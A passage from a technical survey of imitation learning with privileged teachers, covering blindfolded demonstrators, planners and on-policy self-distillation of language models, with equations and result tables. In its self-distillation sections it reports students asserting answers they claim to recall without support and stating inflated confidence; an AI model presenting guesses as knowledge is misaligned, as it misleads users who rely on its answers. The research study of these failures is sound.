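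Reinforcement learning from the student's observations also solved both grid tasks, so RAIL's advantage there is only over the imitation methods. RAIL did beat reinforcement learning in CollectHealth and in a simulated running task, where the observations are more complex. The gain probably comes from inputs that are easier to learn from, since the teacher's policy should have no more information about the hidden facts than the student has.

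RAIL requires a reward and pairs of teacher and student observations from the same moments. Nobody has proved that its encoders remove all private information. If the context becomes apparent only gradually, the input must also include the student's history, because the encoders can keep only what both inputs contain.

### Hiding the answer from human demonstrators

If a trainer cannot retrain a human expert, they can hide information from the expert instead. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) cover part of the demonstrator's view and then clone the demonstrations as usual. In the sign example, a demonstrator who cannot see the prize's location must read the sign, so a clone learns to read it too and earns 0.9.

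Hiding the context from the demonstrator can also prevent self-delusion. If the demonstrator knows nothing about θ beyond what the imitator's history contains, the action factors cancel from the belief over θ, as they do for any blind policy, so the observational and interventional policies are the same.

In their experiments, Zisselman and colleagues tested for a different benefit, whether demonstrations that include exploration help a clone handle new tasks. The recordings kept the full images, so the imitator could see what the demonstrator could not.

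Their theorem bounds the expected difference in return between the best policy for each task and the clone:

```
gap  ≲  R·H · [ e_expert + e_train + √( I · |A| · log(|A|/δ) / m ) + log(|Π|·m/δ) / n ]
```

- I is the amount of information about the task in the demonstrator's internal state.
- m is the number of tasks demonstrated, and n is the number of demonstrations of each.
- e_expert is how often the demonstrator's choices differ from the optimal ones, and e_train is the clone's error rate on the training data.
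- R is the maximum total reward, H the episode length, |A| the number of actions and |Π| the number of policies the clone could learn.
- The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the symbol ≲ hides constants and smaller terms.

Cutting I to a quarter halves the third term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. But a blindfold can also increase e_expert. Zisselman and colleagues argue that e_expert can be zero when only success earns a reward and a blindfolded demonstrator can still succeed. It is not zero in the sign example, where reading carries a penalty of 0.1. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not directly cover their robot experiment, in which the arm moves continuously.

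In that experiment, people watched through cameras on a robot arm's wrist as they operated the arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. To blindfold the operators, software masked the hole in the live video, so they had to search for the right angle. Another version added random noise to the image instead. The clones in the table below learned from demonstrations with only two shapes, a square and a star.

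| What the demonstrator saw | Successful demonstrations | Clone's success on a plus shape | Clone's success on an ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Masked hole | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding too much is harmful. At the highest noise level, the demonstrators failed 42% of the time, and the clone trained on their demonstrations did little better on the plus shape than one trained on clear-view demonstrations. Zisselman and colleagues warn that too little obstruction produces no exploration, while too much can make the demonstrator's behavior close to a random walk. They add that each domain may need its own blindfold, and they leave open how to find the right amount of obstruction.

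Exploring takes longer, so blindfolded demonstrations also contain more data. The researchers used a maze video game to test whether this explained the benefit. Ordinary players saw the whole maze, while blindfolded players saw only the area around their character. Each group provided 2,000 demonstrations on 100 levels. On new levels, clones of the blindfolded players scored 6.37 and clones of the ordinary players scored 3.35. Increasing the ordinary group's data to 4,608 demonstrations, which contained slightly more steps than the blindfolded group's data, raised its clones' score only to 3.65. The benefit in the maze therefore came mainly from how the players behaved rather than from the amount of data.

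The method needs no reward or simulator and works with ordinary cloning, provided the imitator has a memory. It also requires new demonstrations, so it cannot be applied to existing recordings of experts who already knew the hidden context.

### Choosing what a planning program knows

When the expert is a program, a trainer can specify exactly what it knows. Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, did this for a simulated robot that had to find as many objects of a given type as possible within a limited number of steps. They compared an informed planner, which knew where every target was, with a searching planner, which had to estimate what was in rooms it had not yet entered, using records of other buildings and what it could see through doorways.

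Both planners use the same recursion, where s is what the planner knows and b is the number of steps left:

```
V(s, b)  =  max over actions a of   E[ objects found + V(s′, b − cost of a) ]
```

The expectation covers all the buildings that fit what the planner knows. Only one building fits what the informed planner knows, so it plans a route. The searching planner has to weigh a visible chair against a room that might contain several chairs.

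Meher and colleagues trained copies of the same navigation model, which chooses movements from video and written instructions, on equal numbers of examples from each planner. They trained another copy on examples from a simple explorer that heads for unexplored areas without estimating what they contain. The table shows the percentage of reachable targets found in ten new buildings.

| Steps allowed | 150 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
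|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed planner | 91.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Searching planner | 45.7% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Student of the informed planner | 28.3% | 45.0% | 58.6% | 65.5% |
| Student of the searching planner | 31.6% | 58.0% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Student of the simple explorer | 25.6% | 44.5% | 54.6% | 68.5% |

The searching planner was a weaker expert than the informed planner, but students trained on it performed better at every budget. This fits the averaging argument, since the informed planner's students learn a mixture of routes to targets they cannot see.

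The evidence has limits. Meher and colleagues note that the planners differ in other ways, because one plans room by room and the other object by object. The 95% confidence intervals for their students, roughly ±7 points, overlap at every budget. The intervals are also calculated as if episodes in the same building were independent, so they may be too narrow.

Hiding the targets from the expert was not enough to produce a good student, because the expert also has to search well. The simple explorer did not know where the targets were, yet its student did worse than the informed planner's at three of the four budgets.

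Memory was another obstacle. With 800 or 2,000 steps, more than nine in ten forward moves by the student trained to imitate the searching planner covered ground it had already crossed. The method needs no reward to train the student, but it needs annotated maps and a planner that can search.

### When an informed expert is still worth imitating

These remedies all take extra work, whereas copying an informed expert is often fast and effective. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies when such copying, which it calls distillation, does as well as reinforcement learning from the learner's own observations.

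The theoretical model is the perturbed Block MDP. At each step, the learner's observation identifies the current state with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, it comes from an arbitrary distribution and may be misleading. For example, a sensor might usually show the true state but sometimes show a wrong one.

How well distillation works in this model depends on whether the state changes predictably. If it does, evidence accumulates and the learner's uncertainty soon shrinks. A learner that averages the expert's actions over a correct belief then loses at most an amount proportional to δ over an episode of any length. If the state changes randomly, uncertainty returns at every step. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the difference between the expert's episodes and those of any imitator grows in proportion to δH, up to a limit, where H is the number of steps.

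Suppose observations are unreliable 1% of the time, rewards total at most 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps. Ignoring constants, the loss in the predictable case is about 0.01. In the random case, the mismatch between the learner's behavior and the expert's is close to its maximum. A large mismatch does not necessarily mean a large loss of reward, because a learner can behave differently from the expert and still do well.

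Reinforcement learning can take advantage of that because it looks for the best action given the learner's own observations. When δ is small, its error bound shrinks as the learner uses more of its recent observations, even if the state changes randomly. However, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of observations it uses.

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert received the full state, and the learner received only the last three observations. Without motor noise, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the other two. As the researchers added more motor noise to the humanoid and dog, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger. Longer histories sometimes helped reinforcement learning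 but did not help DAgger.

Song and colleagues also found that the best expert for the task was not always the best one to copy. In an environment with a motor noise level of 0.2, some experts trained with more noise produced better students, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. They suggest that noise makes an expert act more alike in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses those states. They regard this as a lightweight version of methods like A2D that adapt the expert, but without joint training. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no noise.

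A hidden context that never changes is favourable in one respect, because the learner can accumulate evidence about it. But the model also assumes that observations are informative whatever the learner does. That is true of a camera that usually shows snow on the road, but not of a sign that the learner must choose to read. Song and colleagues recognise that distillation cannot encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information.

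A trainer who knows θ in simulation can check for this problem by running the earlier classifier test twice, once on the interventional policy's histories and once on those of a blind policy that tries a wider range of actions. If the test succeeds only on the blind policy's histories, the environment contains evidence that the interventional policy never collects. If that evidence is worth collecting, the trainer needs rewards or an expert who has to search for it.

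## Language models trained on text or teachers with extra information

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. This is behaviour cloning on histories, where the next token is the expert's action and the text before it is the history. The writers are the privileged experts. For example, someone who answers a question about a restaurant's menu has usually read the menu, but the menu may not appear in the text.

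### When a model treats its own words as a writer's

Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined conversation. A customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos instead and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it still answers cheeseburgers.

They explain the error with a four-word sequence. The user types the first word, the model generates the second, the user types the third, and the model predicts the fourth. Here θ is whatever the writers knew or intended that their text does not reveal.

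```
Second word as a writer's:       p(θ) · P(x_1 | θ) · P(x_2 | θ, x_1) · P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2)
Second word as the model's own:  p(θ) · P(x_1 | θ) ·                   P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2)
```

Each line is proportional to a belief about θ. The second line, the belief after x_1, do(x_2), x_3, leaves out only the factor for the model's own choice, as in the earlier formulas. The word x_2 still appears in the last factor because the user's next word is a reply to it.

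Suppose restaurants serve either burgers or tacos, equally often, and staff in the training text name the right one 95% of the time. Customers contradict 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A model with no information about the restaurant outputs "burgers", and the customer contradicts it. If the model treats its answer as a staff member's, the probability that the restaurant serves burgers is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.035), or 73%. If it treats the answer as an intervention, the probability is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%.

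As with snow on the camera, the difference is small if the model can infer θ from the rest of the text, for example because the menu is in the prompt. Ortega and colleagues expect a large difference when the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. In the extreme case, a model's output becomes part of the web text used to train later models, and retraining reinforces the errors in it.

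In a conversation, marking who chose each action means labelling each turn with its speaker. This helps only if the training data give the label the right meaning. If people who could see the hidden context wrote the assistant's turns, the assistant label still refers to someone who knows that context.

The four-word example is exact, but applying it to a real language model takes some interpretation. Nobody can list the possible values of θ for a web page. Unlike ice on the road, many facts, such as a person's birthplace, stay the same from one document to the next, so they are hidden only in the sense that the model has not learned them.

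A model's own text can also be evidence, just as an agent's earlier choices can reflect observations it has since forgotten. In a long calculation, the intermediate results a model writes down preserve work it could not repeat in one step. The model should trust these results as far as its own accuracy justifies, rather than as much as it would trust a careful writer's.

To test for self-delusion, an experimenter could place the same statement in the model's turn and in another speaker's turn, and compare the model's trust in each with how often each speaker is right. Poor performance after a bad start is weaker evidence of self-delusion. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut off solutions to maths problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and had it continue them. It reached the right answer from 37% of the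 openings of failed solutions and 95% of the openings of successful ones. Too much trust in its own errors could contribute to that difference, but the failed solutions may also have come from harder problems.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Suppose the examples are questions about the birthplaces of little-known people, answered by writers who looked up each town and named it without hedging. If the model has no information about which of ten towns is right, its log-loss is lowest when it names each one 10% of the time.

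It never answers "I don't know", because no writer did, just as the imitator in the earlier example never read the sign.

When a model averages over informed writers who name different towns, it becomes uncertain about the town. But the writers all state their answers without hedging, so the model learns to do the same, even though it can only guess.

This prediction assumes an ideal imitator of those examples, but a real network might carry over admissions of ignorance from other text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites another explanation for such guesses, a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that language models have an incentive, as in a test, to give plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. Either way, a trainer could check which facts the model has already learned and change the other answers to "I don't know".

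### One model as both teacher and student

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) makes the missing information explicit. Two groups proposed versions of it independently in early 2026, according to a review by Robert and Qader (2026), *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In the standard version, each training step runs as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt, often limited to 1,024 tokens.
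2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's attempt.
3. At each position in the attempt, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The method doesn't need a larger teacher and gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. Robert and Qader report that, in the founding paper, the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best checkpoint. The other version replaces the teacher's worked solution with feedback from running the student's program.

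As in DAgger, a teacher with extra information labels the student's own histories, so the student's past tokens add no false evidence about the solution. The student still has to predict a teacher whose extra information it cannot see.

### The best student is an average of teachers

Let z be the problem and the student's attempt so far, and r the solution that only the teacher sees. The teacher's probabilities are q(a | z, r) and the student's are p(a | z). Hossain and colleagues derive the best student from the forward KL, which measures how far the student is from the teacher, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The loss splits into two parts:

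```
E_r[ KL( q(·|z,r) ‖ p(·|z) ) ]  =  E_r[ KL( q(·|z,r) ‖ q̄(·|z) ) ]  +  KL( q̄(·|z) ‖ p(·|z) )

where   q̄(a|z)  =  Σ_r  P(r|z) · q(a|z,r)
```

Only the second part depends on the student, and it is zero when p equals q̄. The best student therefore predicts the average of the teacher's predictions over all solutions that fit what it has seen. This average is the interventional policy, with the solution as the hidden context.

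The first part remains no matter how long training lasts. It equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution, given z, which is the average number of bits the token would reveal about the solution.

Suppose the next token should be 7 or 9, depending on the solution, and both are equally likely given z. The teacher gives the right token a probability of 90% and the other 10%, so its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The best student gives each token 50%, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The difference, 0.53 bits per prediction, is the loss that remains. In general, the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average.

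The link to hidden context is again partly an interpretation. Hossain and colleagues point out that each problem comes with one fixed solution, which a sufficiently capable student could work out. Whether the solution counts as hidden therefore depends on the student's ability.

The standard method also doesn't minimise exactly this loss, because it caps the contribution of each token in the vocabulary at 0.05. When the teacher gives a token much more probability than the student does, the contribution reaches the cap and no longer pushes the student to raise that token's probability. In Hossain and colleagues' measurements, the cap removed 94% to 97% of the positive contributions to the loss, so real students won't necessarily approach the average teacher.

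### What goes wrong

Hossain and colleagues used their continuation test to measure how much of the teacher's advantage comes from the solution. They had the same model continue each opening and varied the extra text in its prompt.

| Extra text | Qwen3-1.7B, failed attempts | Qwen3-1.7B, successful attempts | Qwen3-4B, failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 99% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% | 59% |
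| Unrelated solution | 32% | 91% | 37% |
| None | 37% | 95% | 50% |

The solution helps mainly on failed attempts, where the student would most need that help but cannot reproduce it. In OPSD training at these two sizes, about 70% of attempts never reached a verified answer, many because they ran out of tokens. The gain over the original model fell from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B.

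Even with the full solution, the 1.7B teacher did not recover from 23% of the failed openings. An ideal expert would recognise the student's mistakes, but this teacher is a language model that processes them as its own earlier text, so it may partly continue as if they were correct.

#### Answers from nowhere

Students can learn to act as if they still had the solution. In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted cases where a student asserted an unsupported answer and built a derivation around it. In one case, the student's derivation failed, and it wrote that it recalled an answer, which was wrong.

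Across five Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, the average rate of these claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 attempts during training, while average accuracy on competition problems fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. The claims are a sign of the problem but explain little of the drop in accuracy, since their rate rose by only 0.24 percentage points while accuracy fell by 6.4.

#### Confidence without the evidence

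Zhang, Peng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each answer. On science questions, one form of self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 90% to 97%. On tool-use tasks, it rose from 97% to nearly 100%, although only 68% of the answers were right.

They describe this as worsening overconfidence, but in their own figures the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank after distillation in all eight comparisons. On the science questions, for instance, accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, and the gap shrank from 59 points to 48. The model sometimes became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On tool use, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because nearly every answer received the same score. This measure worsened in two of four comparisons and improved in the other two.

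They argue correctly that an informed teacher is less uncertain than the student, but their conclusion that matching it must sharpen the student's predictions does not follow. In the 7-or-9 example, the best student still gives each token 50%, even under the reverse KL their method uses, which weights differences by the student's probabilities. Stated confidence can rise simply because teachers who have seen the solution are all confident, whatever the solution is.

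#### Less checking and less variety

The same reasoning suggests students would learn to check their work less, since a teacher with the solution has little reason to write "wait" or try another approach. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues found relative losses of up to 17% across five thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A 17% loss would lower a score of 60% to about 50%. The same kind of information helped instruction-tuned models, which have less of this checking behaviour to lose.

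A direct test gives the explanation only limited support. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) confirmed that informed teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in Qwen3-1.7B's attempts. But when they removed or reduced the training loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy did not improve. The test relaxed the pressure against checking but did not reward checking. It also used short attempts written without thinking, whereas Kaur and colleagues found the losses in thinking models.

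A higher average score can also hide a loss of variety in the student's solutions. Robert and Qader cite a study in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student became more reliable with its usual approaches but lost some rarer ones that also worked.

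### Giving both sides the same information

If the mismatch in information causes the harm, removing it should help. Wu and colleagues kept the teacher that sees the solution but, when comparing the student with it, let the student see its whole attempt while predicting each token. Late in training, this reduced unsupported claims by 45% compared with OPSD and raised accuracy by 6.2 points.

The control is imperfect because the teacher and student see different complete solutions, and the student's may be wrong. A model that can see the token it has to predict also has an easier task, so training may change its behaviour less when that text is absent. The 6.2 points roughly cancel the earlier fall of 6.3, so the control may have worked mainly by leaving the original model unchanged.

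Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, ran a different control, using hints that did not give away the answer. When only the teacher or only the student received the hints, performance improved early in training and then declined, and the student's predictions lost most of their variety. When both received them, performance did not decline, but the final gain was smaller than with ordinary distillation, where neither had hints. In both studies, giving the teacher and student the same information seems to prevent harm, but it does not by itself teach the student what the extra information was meant to convey.

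### Why some students improve

Much of the benefit of self-distillation does not depend on the teacher seeing the solution. Many experiments pair a model in direct mode, as the student, with the same model in thinking mode, as the teacher. The student can then learn reasoning habits that the model already had in thinking mode.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, separated the two effects. The table gives average scores on competition problems for three Qwen3 models, all tested in thinking mode. The original models averaged 53.5%.

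| Student's mode in training | Teacher's mode | Teacher sees solution | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Thinking | Yes | 56.2% |
| Direct | Thinking | No | 55.4% |
| Thinking | Thinking | Yes | 50.7% |
| Thinking | Direct | Yes | 36.6% |

The first two rows differ by less than a point, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode. This kind of teaching works because the student can adopt a more careful style without having the solution.

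Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that with the teacher and student both in direct mode, Qwen3-8B improved more when trained with solutions to other problems than with correct solutions. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% before training to 67.6% with solutions to other problems and 59.5% with correct solutions. With a thinking teacher, it scored 59.4% with the correct solution and 60.3% with none. They trained each version only once, but these results make it hard to attribute the large gains to knowledge of the solution.

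The content of the reference can still matter. Zhang, Chow and colleagues built a set of 5,319 problems with six kinds of reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. In Qwen3-1.7B, training without any reference raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and a polished solution added another 1.3, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added two points halfway through training. In contrast to Shrestha and Tessier's result, replacing a genuine reference with one from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points. They used a thinking teacher and tested the student in thinking mode, which may explain the difference.

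#### Length and mode of the student's attempts

Zhang, Chow and colleagues also replaced short direct attempts with long thinking ones, keeping the teacher, problems and references the same. This turned gains into losses in both model families. The mode, the length and the share of each attempt that received feedback all changed, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

Li, Xue and colleagues kept the modes matched and varied the length limit on training attempts. Thinking models steadily lost accuracy as the limit rose from 128 to 6,144 tokens, although some gained slightly at the shortest lengths. Longer training also generally lowered scores. A trainer should therefore compare several checkpoints and attempt lengths before attributing a gain or loss to the reference.

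#### The kind of information

Robert and Qader propose that extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. They cite two comparisons to support this. In one, a critique that changed only the wrong steps in the student's attempt led to a score 5.3 points higher than a full reference solution did. In the other, by Yu and colleagues, a final answer alone lowered a student's score on a Chinese exam benchmark from 63.0 to 59.5, while step-by-step hints raised it to 71.3. That study used a stronger teacher, so it does not show what the same hints would do in self-distillation.

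The criterion fits the theory because when the student can recover the information, there is little mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden solution. But it does not predict every result. In Zhang, Chow and colleagues' experiments, the bare answer and the full trace produced almost identical gains of 2.4 points, and neither clearly beat training without a reference. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking of information types.

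### Proposed fixes

The most precise fix, CaOPD from Zhang, Peng and colleagues, corrects the student's stated confidence. The student attempts each problem several times without seeing the solution, and its success rate replaces the confidence statement in the training text. The student still learns its reasoning from the informed teacher.

For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fix cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 points to less than 1, and accuracy rose from 68% to 71%. On the science questions, the model became underconfident by 12 points. Eight attempts per problem were enough in the tests. The main experiments covered two models and two kinds of task and checked each answer automatically, so the fix is well supported where such checks exist.

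DAPD, Wu and colleagues' method, keeps the usual loss and adds comparisons in which both sides see a complete solution or neither does. It also has the model predict the reference solution using its own attempt as a guide. On six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 54.5% before training, 55.3% with OPSD and 57.3% with DAPD. DAPD also reduced unsupported claims by 73% late in training, and its gains persisted in models up to 32B, a size at which OPSD's gains had almost vanished. But the best settings varied with model size, and Wu and colleagues compared settings on the same competition benchmarks they used to report results, so some of DAPD's advantage may come from choosing settings that suited those benchmarks.

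They also reran two competing methods under the same conditions. Purified OPSD estimates what a teacher would predict from the answer without the problem, and removes that part of its feedback. It scored 56.3%. DOPD gives both teacher and student the hints, and follows the teacher more closely where their predictions still differ. It scored 53.5%, below the original model. Yu and colleagues had reported that DOPD beat ordinary distillation by 7.5 points on language tasks, but they designed it to combine a stronger teacher with the student's own predictions. If the teacher is a copy of the student, it isn't stronger, so DOPD loses that advantage.

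OASIS, from Hossain and colleagues, avoids training on the attempts where the student most needs the solution. It samples eight of the student's attempts per problem and trains on the shortest one with a correct final answer. Instead of a written solution, the teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually one that failed the answer check. OASIS improved on the original model by 3.6 points at 1.7B parameters, 3.8 at 4B and 3.2 at 8B.

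Part of OASIS's advantage over OPSD depended on the amount of training. When OPSD trained on 12,800 problems, it scored 63.6% with the 4B model and 64.8% with the 8B model, compared with 63.7% and 65.8% for OASIS. OASIS used about a quarter as many training problems and no written solutions, but it generated four times as many attempts. Most results come from a single training run, and each competition benchmark has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points.

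There is also evidence against discarding failures. Robert and Qader cite a study that found distillation most useful on wrong attempts, where the student has something to correct. Giving the teacher hints the student could have worked out might make those attempts useful again, but nobody has directly compared this with OASIS.

Keeping only successful attempts carries a further risk if the attempts serve as the labels. Suppose a model must guess between two values, and only the right guess leads to a correct answer. Every guess left in the data is then right, so a model that copies the text learns to continue as if its own guesses were informed, which is another case of self-delusion. OASIS reduces this risk because its labels are the teacher's predictions, and the teacher usually hasn't seen the solution either.
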